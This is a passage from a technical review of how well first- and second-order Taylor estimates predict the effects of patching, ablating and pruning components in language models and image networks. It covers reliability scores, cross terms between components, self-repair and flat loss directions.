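| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

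The curvature term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. It removed 34% to 62% of the first-order error on names, except in Pythia-410M, but only 4% to 17% on facts. The most impressive result, the fall from 7.41% to 0.62%, is also the most doubtful. According to the study, the other columns of this row are empty because the Greater-Than task does not suit Gemma. The task patches one token for a two-digit number, but Gemma splits such numbers into several tokens.

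The curvature term more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M with names because the steps were too long for the expansion to be accurate, and adding a third-order term did not help. Splitting each step into five reduced the error to 18.03%, only slightly better than the first-order estimate.

In the study's text, the curvature term cuts the error on the top five heads by 72% to 90%, much more than in this table. Those figures match the study's median results for all heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error over all heads fell from 5.4% to 0.5%, a 90% reduction, while the error for the five strongest heads on facts fell by 14%. Most heads have small effects and nearly linear responses, so they are the easiest to correct, but the strongest five matter more for studying what a model does.

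The errors of integrated gradients also cast doubt on the reference values. The method sums the slope along the whole path, so with enough points it must match the measured effect exactly, which is why the study calls it the accuracy ceiling. But on facts it leaves errors of 32% to 64%, and the five-step method, which samples the path differently, leaves almost the same errors. On Pythia-410M with names, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%. Either the effect changes abruptly at places on the path that both methods skip, or the gradients and the measurements describe slightly different interventions. The study does not test which explanation is right, but a gate of 0.99, as described for measuring the true loss change, would separate them.

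### Curvature at the component and beyond it

Zhang and Wang also tested whether the curvature of a neuron's own nonlinear function predicts the error. The curvature of the output measure along the whole path from the neuron's input was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two curvatures was 0.04. Correcting the prediction with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. They conclude that the main source of error is the later layers.

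The comparison leaves out a factor. Let z be a neuron's input, f(z) its output and M the output measure. By the chain rule, the curvature in z is

M″f′(z)² + M′f″(z),

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of M in the neuron's output. The study's local estimate uses f″(z) without M′. If f″ is 0.4 and M′ is −0.05, the neuron's own nonlinearity contributes −0.02, but the estimate uses 0.4, which has the wrong sign and is 20 times too large. M′ varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so a correlation near zero would be expected even if the local nonlinearity caused most of the error.

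The study's other results suggest that for neurons, much of the first-order error comes from the neuron's own activation function. Replacing a neuron's input has the same effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value, as Kramár and colleagues note. Yet in Pythia-2.8B, the median first-order error was 35.4% when the step was in the neuron's input and 6.2% when it was in the output. Adding the curvature term reduced the input error to 15.6% but barely changed the output error, which fell to 6.1%. Taking the step in the output is therefore more accurate than correcting a step in the input, and it takes less computation.

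A head's output has no such local function, and the error comes from the later layers. The study's estimates of how fast the curvature changes support this for GPT-2. The median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, and most failures of the cubic bound on the remainder occurred in the first layer. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend with depth, so Asiaee's inference that the quadratic works better near the output may not hold for every architecture.

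### The reliability score

Whether to trust a first-order estimate depends on how large the omitted curvature term is. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|,

the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. Despite its name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. They prove that the relative error of attribution patching lies between (1 − a)R and (1 + a)R, where a is the cubic bound on the remainder divided by the curvature term, provided a is below 1.

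In the two-label example, R is 0.141/0.072, or about 2, so the score correctly flags the estimate. But the true error is 8.4 times the first-order estimate, so the score can detect this kind of failure without measuring its size. The remainder could be as large as 1.03, so a is 7.3 and the guarantee does not apply.

On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. Its AUC for detecting errors above 50% was 0.70, meaning that a component with a large error had a 70% probability of scoring higher than one without, where random scores would give 50%. Flagging every component with R above 0.3 selected 40% of them and caught 89% of the large errors. Large errors occurred in 36% of the flagged components and about 3% of the unflagged ones.

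The score did much better once Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the shortest steps or the smallest effects. In each remaining quarter, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model tested. The weak overall result probably reflects components whose true effect is so close to zero that any error is relatively large. A user can sort components by step length in advance, but sorting them by true effect requires the measurements that the score is meant to make unnecessary.

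The study proposes scoring every component and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 with names, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. However, the correction just adds the curvature term, which the score already includes, so correcting every component takes no extra compute after scoring. Selecting components saves compute only if the next stage takes more compute than scoring, as a multi-step correction might, and an exact patch is the better choice for that stage. With a higher threshold of 0.3, correcting the flagged components reduced the median error by only 10% to 30% in three models, far less than correcting all components.

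### A head that the gradient missed

In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11), which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by first-order estimate, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. Its measured effect was 0.765 and its first-order estimate was 0.174. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the measured effect, and the rank to 12th. R was 1.32, well above the threshold, but the true error in the first-order estimate was 3.4 times the estimate itself.

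Corrections of this kind improved the choice of heads near the cutoff. On this task, attribution patching found 19 of the true top 20 heads and the quadratic estimate found all 20. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, the share of the true top five heads found rose from 70.1% to 72.5% with the curvature term and to 83.2% with five steps. The full rankings of heads hardly changed, with Kendall correlations rising by at most 0.015 across the tasks. On Pythia-410M with names, the score for the order of the top five heads fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.70.

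### Splitting the step

Dividing the patch into K equal parts and computing a new expansion at the start of each means that each expansion covers a shorter distance. The remainder bound for each part is K³ times smaller, and there are K parts, so the total bound is K² times smaller. In the two-label example, where the measured change is 0.675, this method gives the following results.

| Parts K | Estimate | Error |
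|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.006 |

Going from K = 5 parts to K = 10 divides the error by four, as the K² rule predicts. The gains at smaller K fall short of the rule because the parts are still too long for it to apply. On Pythia-410M with names, Zhang and Wang found that most of the improvement came by K = 5, with little beyond K = 10.

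Each part takes two backward passes, so the method with K = 5 takes ten, as many as integrated gradients with ten points. With this equal compute, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and K = 5 was better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that on Pythia-410M, K = 5 had a lower error than integrated gradients with 35 points (18.03% against 18.47%) while using less than a third of the backward passes. But integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 17.26%, lower than either, so this is weak evidence that K = 5 is better.

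### What the correction saves

Zhang and Wang argue for using the curvature term in large models because it takes less compute than integrated gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, integrated gradients with ten points takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The quadratic estimate took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours. Their comparison leaves out exact activation patching, which needs one forward pass per head, or 1,024 per prompt, and no backward passes. They had to run exact patching anyway to calculate the errors in their tables.

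The follow-up study timed these corrections on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. Correcting 256 neurons took about 19 seconds per layer with single Hessian-vector products and about 132 seconds with four steps. Patching every neuron in the layer exactly took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, so the four-step correction was slower than exact patching. The single products were faster only because they covered under 2% of the neurons. At the same rate, the whole layer would take about 17 minutes.

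Computing curvature for single heads and neurons is worthwhile only if one pass covers many components. Attribution patching covers many components in one pass, and exactly patching the highest-ranked ones afterward removes the worst errors.

Zhang and colleagues also used exact patches to correct the estimates for components they hadn't patched. The error in a head's estimate tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so they measured some heads exactly on 50 prompts and added each head's average error to its estimates on new prompts. For factual completion, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. On each prompt they had mostly measured the heads with large estimates, and a head's error may be different on prompts where its estimate is large. The same bias appears within a single prompt. When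 they shifted all the other estimates by the median error of the largest ones, the error on the names task in Gemma-2-9B nearly doubled.

### How far the results carry over to ablation

Most of these tests use short prompts that differ in one token, and the resulting changes in activation are often smaller than the change to zero. For a few models, the study also set the activations to zero, as head pruning does.

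| Model and task | First order | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 9.4 | 4.7 |

These are median percentage errors over all heads, so the errors may be much larger for the strongest heads. The curvature term still cut the median error by half to five sixths, which suggests that a quadratic approximation can predict the effect of zeroing a typical head.

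For heads that attend mostly to the start-of-text token, the effect of an ablation can depend heavily on what replaces the head's output. Sok and colleagues found that removing one such head at a time barely changed accuracy on a multiple-choice test in three models. They suggest that these heads add nearly the same vector on every input. If so, patching in the output from a matched prompt is a step close to zero and shows no effect, while zeroing the output is a step as long as the whole vector. A small predicted effect for the patch therefore doesn't imply a small effect from zeroing the head.

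The choice of output measure matters less than one might expect, though the evidence is narrow. On 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the curvature term reduced the error by 72% for the raw logit and 62% for the log-probability. The errors for the probability and its logarithm were almost identical, which happens only when the patches barely change the probability. Removing an important component can change it a lot, as in the two-label example.

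The study's comparison with other first-order methods is also incomplete. Zhang and Wang leave Kramár and colleagues' improved estimates out of the main table, saying that they work at a different level of detail. A smaller test on Pythia-410M includes these estimates. Their median error on heads is 2.9%, compared with 4.4% for plain attribution patching and 1.0% for the quadratic estimate. Zhang and Wang wrote their own implementation for this test, and they say it handles cancellation by suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes. Kramár and colleagues instead block the gradient through one whole layer at a time, so the test may understate the accuracy of the published method.

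## Removing many components at once

Pruning deletes hundreds of heads or millions of weights, and interpretability researchers often ablate sets of components that they think perform a task together. Adding up the predicted rise in loss for each component can give a total far smaller or far larger than the rise from removing them all at once, even if each prediction is exact.

### Cross terms

Give each of n components its own gate. Removing them all moves every gate from 1 to 0, and the quadratic prediction for the joint removal is

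−Σᵢ Lᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Lᵢᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Lᵢⱼ.

Lᵢ and Lᵢᵢ are the slope and curvature of the loss at gate i, and the cross term Lᵢⱼ is how fast the slope at gate i changes as gate j moves. The first two sums are the total of the single-component predictions, so adding up single scores leaves out every cross term. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 cross terms.

When the cross term is positive, removing both components raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases. In the earlier two-weight example, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, but a cross term of 0.9 brings the increase from deleting both to 1.9. Negative cross terms arise when one component affects the loss through another. Suppose the loss is 1 − ab, where a and b are the gates of two components in series. Removing either one eliminates the output and raises the loss by 1, so removing both also raises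 it by 1. The single predictions add up to 2, and the cross term of −1 brings the joint prediction to 1, which is exact.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured such dependencies between heads on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Some early heads track positions or repeated words, and some later heads rely on this information. In all 36 of these pairs of an early and a later head, each head had a smaller effect once the other was removed. The interactions ranged in size from 0.004 to 0.503.

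Cross terms can be large in real networks. Asiaee took random blocks of 32 units from the last hidden layer of a small image network and computed each block's curvature matrix. On average, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the off-diagonal part was 0.849 times that of the whole matrix, so the off-diagonal entries hold about 72% of the sum of squares. They outnumber the diagonal entries 31 to 1, so a typical off-diagonal entry is only about 29% as large as a typical diagonal one. Their effect on a joint prediction depends on their signs. If all 32 units had the same curvature and were changed by the same amount, the cross terms would typically add up to about 40% of the diagonal total if their signs were random, and to about nine times that total if they all had the same sign.

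In language models, cross terms also link attention units to neurons. *CoCurve* (2026) scaled each cross term by the curvatures of its two units. In five models, the average cross term between an attention unit and a neuron unit was 0.74 to 0.98 times as large as the average between two units of the same kind. *CoCurve* then removed either a set of strongly coupled units or a set of weakly coupled ones, matched unit by unit on their single scores. Removing the strongly coupled units lowered results in 19 of 20 groups of tests, by up to 23.7 points. Single scores could not have predicted this, because they were matched in the two sets.

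### Redundant components

The Hessian's cross terms help only if the interaction between components affects the curvature at the intact network. Suppose two components output a and b, and the loss is 1 − min(1, a + b). At a = b = 1, the loss is 0 and stays 0 under small changes to either output, so the gradient and Hessian are both zero. The second-order prediction is therefore no change in loss, but setting both outputs to zero raises the loss to 1.

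| Removed | Output | Measured rise in loss | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second component | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is constant around the intact network, so the gradient and the whole Hessian are zero, including the cross term. The joint prediction therefore misses the entire effect. Measuring each ablation separately would not help, since neither one changes the loss on its own.

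Recomputing the derivatives after the first removal helps only if that removal takes the network out of the flat region. If a = b = 0.9, removing the first component raises the loss by 0.1. The slope at the second gate is then −0.9, which correctly predicts that the second removal raises the loss by another 0.9. But if a = b = 1.2, the network is still in the flat region after the first removal, and the recomputed prediction is still zero.

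A smooth loss behaves similarly. Suppose two components each add 4 to the logit of the correct label in the two-label example, so the logit difference is 8 with both in place. Removing one raises the loss by 0.018, but removing both raises it by 0.693.

| Estimate for removing both | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two single predictions | 0.008 |
| Joint quadratic prediction with the cross term | 0.013 |
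| Single predictions, recomputed after the first removal | 0.217 |
| Measured | 0.693 |

The cross term is positive, as expected for redundant components, but it is tiny because the intact network is so confident. Recomputing the derivatives after the first removal gives a much better prediction, because the network is then less confident and its derivatives are larger.

Closing n gates together is also a longer step, of length √n, and the bound on the remainder grows with the cube of that length. If the curvature changes equally fast along both paths, the bound for 100 heads is 1,000 times the bound for one head. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which prunes small sets of weights from language models, notes that changing few weights does not by itself make these higher-order terms small.

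Removing the heads in ten rounds of ten, and recomputing the derivatives before each round, reduces the total bound from 1,000 to 316. In general, K rounds divide the bound by √K. Splitting the path of a single component into K parts divides the bound by K². This reduction is larger because the parts lie on one line, while the removals of different components are at right angles to each other.

Experiments on corrupted prompts also give evidence that longer steps cause larger errors. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) moved a language model's hidden state from its value on a clean prompt towards its value on a corrupted one. First-order predictions closely matched the change in the logit when the state had moved a quarter of the way. At the full step, the errors were about eight times larger on prompts where the corruption led to a wrong answer than on prompts where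 the model still answered correctly.

### Pruning in many rounds

Laurent and colleagues tested how much the number of weights removed per round matters. They trained a digit classifier with about 260,000 weights and two networks on CIFAR-10: VGG11, with 9.7 million weights, and an 18-layer residual network. They removed 98.85% of the weights from the digit classifier and 95.6% from each of the other two, using from 1 to 140 rounds. They recomputed the scores before each round and retrained only at the end. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

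They compared four scores: the squared weight; Optimal Brain Damage, which uses the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix; a linear score, which is the absolute value of gradient times weight; and a quadratic score, which combines the gradient and curvature terms before taking the absolute value. Optimal Brain Damage in a single round diverged on all five seeds. Using more rounds greatly reduced the loss change for all three derivative-based scores, but made no difference to pruning by weight size, because the surviving weights don't change between rounds. The table gives the best average loss changes with 140 rounds.

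| Network | Weight size | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 18-layer residual network | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Pruning the residual network by weight size left it little better than guessing, since a network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of 2.30. Even pruning by the quadratic score raised the error rate by 21 percentage points before retraining, compared with 49 for Optimal Brain Damage and 74 for weight size.

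The gradient probably matters so much here because of the cross terms. Each removal step d adds Hd to the gradient, and this product contains the cross terms between the removed weights and the rest. A score that includes the recomputed gradient therefore accounts for cross terms between rounds, even though it uses only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. It misses the cross terms within a round, but smaller rounds contain fewer of them. Optimal Brain Damage drops the gradient, so it misses both kinds regardless of the number of rounds. This explanation doesn't fit the VGG11 results, where all three derivative-based scores did equally well.

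The linear score was almost as good as the quadratic one. On the residual network the results were 1.36 ± 0.18 and 1.22 ± 0.31, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Laurent and colleagues suggest using the linear score for pruning because it takes less compute. But they report the loss after pruning with each score, not the loss each score predicted, so the experiment shows only which score is better for choosing weights to prune.

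How the removals are divided among rounds also matters. To remove 95.6% of the weights in 14 equal rounds, a pruner deletes 6.8% of the original weights each time, which is 61% of the remaining weights in the last round. An exponential schedule reaches the same total in 14 rounds by removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. It removes fewer weights in each successive round, and its steps are more even in length. Laurent and colleagues found that the equal schedule needed roughly ten times as many rounds to match the exponential one, whose advantage disappeared at 140 rounds.

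Laurent and colleagues also tried a penalty on long steps, adding ½λw² to the score of each weight w. Suppose a weight of 1 has a score of 0.001 and a weight of 0.1 has a score of 0.002. Without the penalty, pruning removes the larger weight first. With λ = 0.01, the scores become 0.006 and 0.00205, and pruning removes the smaller weight first. A very large λ makes any score equivalent to pruning by weight size. The penalty has the same formula as damping, but here it only affects which weights are removed. It helped most on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Laurent and colleagues suggest that these networks have so many weights that each round is still a long step, even with 140 rounds.

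A smaller loss change right after pruning did not reliably lead to a better network after retraining. The rank correlation between the loss change and the final increase in validation error was 0.67 for the digit classifier, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. In the two CIFAR-10 networks, one pass through the training data eliminated the difference in training loss between pruning by the quadratic score and pruning by weight size. Nine combinations of retraining settings did not strengthen the correlation. These results agree with Feng and colleagues' result for exactly measured removal losses.

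### Recomputing scores for whole units

Recomputing the scores also helps when pruning removes whole units. Asiaee removed half of the 256 units in the last hidden layer of the small image network, replacing each with a constant chosen from the quadratic formula. Removing all 128 at once gave a KL divergence of 0.710 from the original network, measured while swapping the activations of some remaining units between inputs. Removing 64, recomputing the scores and removing another 64 reduced the divergence by about a sixth, to 0.597, and raised label agreement between the two networks from 58.4% to 61.4%.

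In the first layer of a small image network, Molchanov and colleagues measured the loss after removing every possible set of k filters. They compared the best set with the one found by greedy search, which removes the least harmful filter, measures the remaining filters again, and repeats. For small k, the best set was not significantly better than the greedy one. Finding the best eight of the layer's 16 filters to remove takes 12,870 measurements, while greedy search takes 100. In their own pruning, they found that a filter's contribution changes as others are removed, and they usually removed about 2% of the original filters per round.

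### Compensation in language models

In language models, removing a head can change what later heads and neurons do, often in a way that makes up for part of what was removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a player is known for. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed.

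Some later attention layers contributed more after the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally push the preferred answer's logit down, pushed less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. So if a layer directly adds 2 to a logit, removing it might lower that logit by only 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's original direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response.

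*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also found self-repair when single heads were removed on ordinary text, including on 1 million tokens with Pythia-1B. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

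Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up what is left. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the scale rises by 2%. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale rose on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most when they replaced its output with its output on other text. It rose on all of those tokens when they set the output to zero, so some of the repair is a side effect of the ablation method.

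### What a second-order term can see of compensation

A gradient from backpropagation includes every path through later layers, so it accounts for compensation that grows in proportion to how much of a component is removed. A measure of the component's direct contribution misses this. Suppose a head adds 2α to a logit at gate α, and later components restore 1.4 once the head is gone. The gradient's prediction depends on how those components respond as α falls from 1 to 0.

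| Restored amount at gate α | First-order prediction | Quadratic prediction | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4(1 − α) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1.4(1 − α)² | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Nothing until α falls below 0.5, then rising to 1.4 | −2 | −2 | −0.6 |

So a second-order term helps only in the second case. In the third, the backup can't be detected locally in the intact network.

There is evidence for both the first case and the third. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families even without an ablation. The next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion when they scaled one layer's contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that a later component opposes an earlier one by a fixed coefficient in the intact model, and that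 deletion only releases this opposition. If so, the gradient should predict much of the compensation. McGrath and colleagues also describe the responses as approximately linear, but they compared different prompts at full ablation, which doesn't show the shape of the response as one gate closes.

The effects of dormant backup heads are harder to predict. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a head that contributed only 0.07 to the difference between the correct and the wrong name in the intact model. Removing the heads that normally copy the correct name raised its contribution to 0.21. A score computed in the intact model would greatly underestimate this head's importance in the damaged model. One possible reason is that the attention softmax is flat at its ends. Running the network at several gate values would show whether the contribution rises gradually.

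Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one after another. As the removals accumulated, backup components contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained. Removing an eleventh head should therefore do more damage than its individual score suggests, because reduced suppression can compensate for little more.

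The opposite error also occurs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen before. It removed the five strongest induction heads, the other heads in a larger group that work with them, and the whole group, each in a separate test. In GPT-2-large, the five heads accounted for only 3.6% of the model's gain from seeing a random sequence a second time. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of removing the two parts separately added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. On the same task, a sum of effects can therefore be too small in one model and too large in another, so no fixed correction factor will work.

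### Predicting and checking a joint removal

When removing components in sequence, it is best to recompute the scores after each removal, or after each small round if there are too many components to do this. It is also best to keep the gradient term, because it includes the cross terms with the components already removed. Rounds of about 2% of the original units are a reasonable starting point for filters. For weights, the number removed per round should shrink as fewer remain.

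For a fixed group of components, such as a set of heads suspected of cooperating, one shared gate can multiply every member's output. One Hessian-vector product gives the curvature of the loss with respect to that gate. This curvature includes the cross terms between all the members, which the prediction needs because the whole group is removed together. If the components are redundant, however, the loss can be as flat with respect to the shared gate as it is with respect to each component's own gate.

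The final step is to run the network with the whole group removed. This takes one forward pass per batch, the same as ablating a single head, so there is little reason to rely on the prediction alone. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures how far two effects are from adding up by taking the joint effect minus the two single effects, then dividing by the sum of the single effects' absolute values. The result is zero if the effects add up exactly. Its absolute value is 0.5 for the two components in series above, and about 18 for the two redundant components in the two-label example.

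During pruning, comparing the measured loss with the running total of predictions after every round shows when the estimates start to fail, in time to go back and take smaller steps. In interpretability work, a head that has a large direct contribution but almost no ablation effect is worth ablating again together with the later heads that respond most to its removal. Ablating every pair misses backups that appear only after three or more removals, which is one reason to ablate random subsets as well.

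## Flat directions where higher-order terms decide the result

When two components are redundant, the loss can be completely flat around the intact network even though removing both does great damage. The same can happen with a single weight. A degenerate direction in weight space is one along which the second derivative of the loss is zero or nearly zero. At a minimum the gradient is also zero, so the quadratic approximation predicts almost no change from a removal along such a direction, which can be exactly right or wrong by a factor of a hundred.

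### Why most directions are flat

Most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are close to zero. Sagun and colleagues computed exact Hessians for small networks and found a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger ones. In a large network, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian must have many zero eigenvalues, because each example adds curvature in only a few directions. With ten labels, each example adds curvature in at most nine directions, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. With 10,000 examples and a million weights, at least 910,000 independent directions therefore have no Gauss-Newton curvature.

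Other flat directions come from the way a network uses its weights. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attention head. The head's value matrix produces the vectors that the head averages, and its output matrix multiplies the average, so only the product of the two matrices affects the network. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. The value vectors in GPT-2 small have 64 numbers, so each head has 64² = 4,096 such directions, and the 144 heads together have 589,824. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights gives another flat direction, as does rescaling the weights that feed a normalisation step.

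Unused capacity also creates flat directions. Suppose two neurons output the same number on every example. A neuron in the next layer adds up their contributions, so raising its weight on one by t and lowering its weight on the other by t leaves the loss unchanged. If the next layer has 512 neurons, this creates 512 flat directions, one for each neuron. Exact matches are rare in real networks, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that near matches leave directions along which the loss hardly changes.

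### Flat everywhere or only nearby

In the example of the two identical neurons, t can be any size. If a removal moves the weights along a direction like this, the prediction of no effect is right. The simplest case is a neuron that outputs zero on every example, so its outgoing weights can take any value. This holds only for those examples, and removing the neuron could still have an effect on an input that activates it.

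A straight step along a flat direction can raise the loss even when the flatness comes from a symmetry. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, ab, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so at a = b = 1 the Hessian gives zero curvature in the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same amount. But changing each weight by t in that direction leaves the curve. The output becomes (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², and the loss rises by ½t⁴.

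This makes Optimal Brain Surgeon's prediction wrong. The method adjusts the surviving weights after a deletion, so to delete b it would raise a from 1 to 2 and predict no increase in the loss. But the output is then 2 × 0 = 0, and the loss rises by 0.5, as much as it would without the adjustment.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw a similar distinction inside a layer. If the activations entering a weight matrix are linearly dependent, the resulting directions are flat at any distance. If the gradients arriving from later layers are linearly dependent, the directions are flat to second order, but higher-order terms can still change the loss. This can happen when a step switches on an inactive ReLU neuron, as in the earlier example of a removed neuron.

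### A well with a nearly flat bottom

The following loss has one weight, with its minimum at w = 1:

L(w) = 0.01(w − 1)² + (w − 1)⁴.

At the minimum, the gradient is zero and the curvature is 0.02. Removing the weight is a step of −1, so the quadratic prediction is ½ × 0.02 × 1² = 0.01. The measured change is L(0) − L(1) = 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, which is 101 times the prediction. The prediction is much more accurate for shorter steps.

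| Distance from w = 1 | Quadratic prediction | Measured rise | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00000101 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.000025 | 0.000031 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |

The quadratic and quartic terms are equal at a distance of 0.1, and beyond it the quadratic prediction accounts for less than half of the rise in loss. This distance is the square root of the ratio of the quadratic coefficient to the quartic one, so a quadratic coefficient 100 times smaller would make it 10 times shorter. Among weights with the same quartic term, the flattest therefore have the shortest range over which their curvature is informative.

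The first three derivatives at w = 1 are all zero, so the error can't be found from the gradient and Hessian there. The fourth derivative is 24, and a fourth-order expansion would be exact. But in a real network, computing fourth derivatives takes far more computation than running the ablation.

### Measuring flatness by volume

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. It describes flatness through volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings around a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, in some cases multiplied by a power of log(1/ε), where λ is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ for the neighbourhood of a single minimum,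 so that it can describe a single trained network.

With one weight and the loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^½. This region has width 2ε^½, so λ is ½. If a network has d weights and the loss curves upwards in every direction, the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. For the loss w⁴, the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A weight that never affects the loss contributes nothing to λ. Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 narrows the region a hundredfold for w², tenfold for w⁴ and not at all for a weight that never affects the loss.

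The Hessian is zero both for w⁴ at its minimum and for the irrelevant weight, but λ differs between them. In general, λ is at least half the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian, and any excess comes from higher-order terms.

The limit ε → 0 creates a difficulty for the well with the nearly flat bottom. Very close to its minimum the quadratic term dominates, so λ is ½, the same as for an ordinary parabola. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same shape, c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, to argue for computing the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε instead of in the limit. For the well above, where c is 0.1, the exponent is 0.50 at a tolerance of 0.000001, 0.33 at 0.0002 and 0.25 at 1.01. (They place the changeover at a loss of about c^¼, but the two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, or 0.0002 here.)

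They call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest picking it to suit the question. For an ablation, a sensible tolerance is the smallest loss change that would matter. If that change is 0.1, the exponent in the limit ε → 0 describes a much smaller neighbourhood than the relevant one.

### How far the samples travel

Computing V(ε) directly is impossible for a real network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Their procedure starts at the trained weights w* and repeats a small update many times. Each update moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. In the long run it visits weights w with a probability proportional to

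exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where n is the number of examples, β sets how strongly the loss counts, and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate of λ is nβ times the amount by which the average loss of the visited weights exceeds L(w*). Without the pull, the average excess is 1/(2nβ) for the loss w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, which gives the correct values of ½ and ¼.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions and for which theory gives the true λ. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. For other networks the true value is usually unknown. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge, and that tuning its settings without a known answer can take substantial resources.

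The strength of the pull, γ, matters most for ablations. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ should let the samples cover the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the pull by measuring a local volume using the KL divergence from the trained network.

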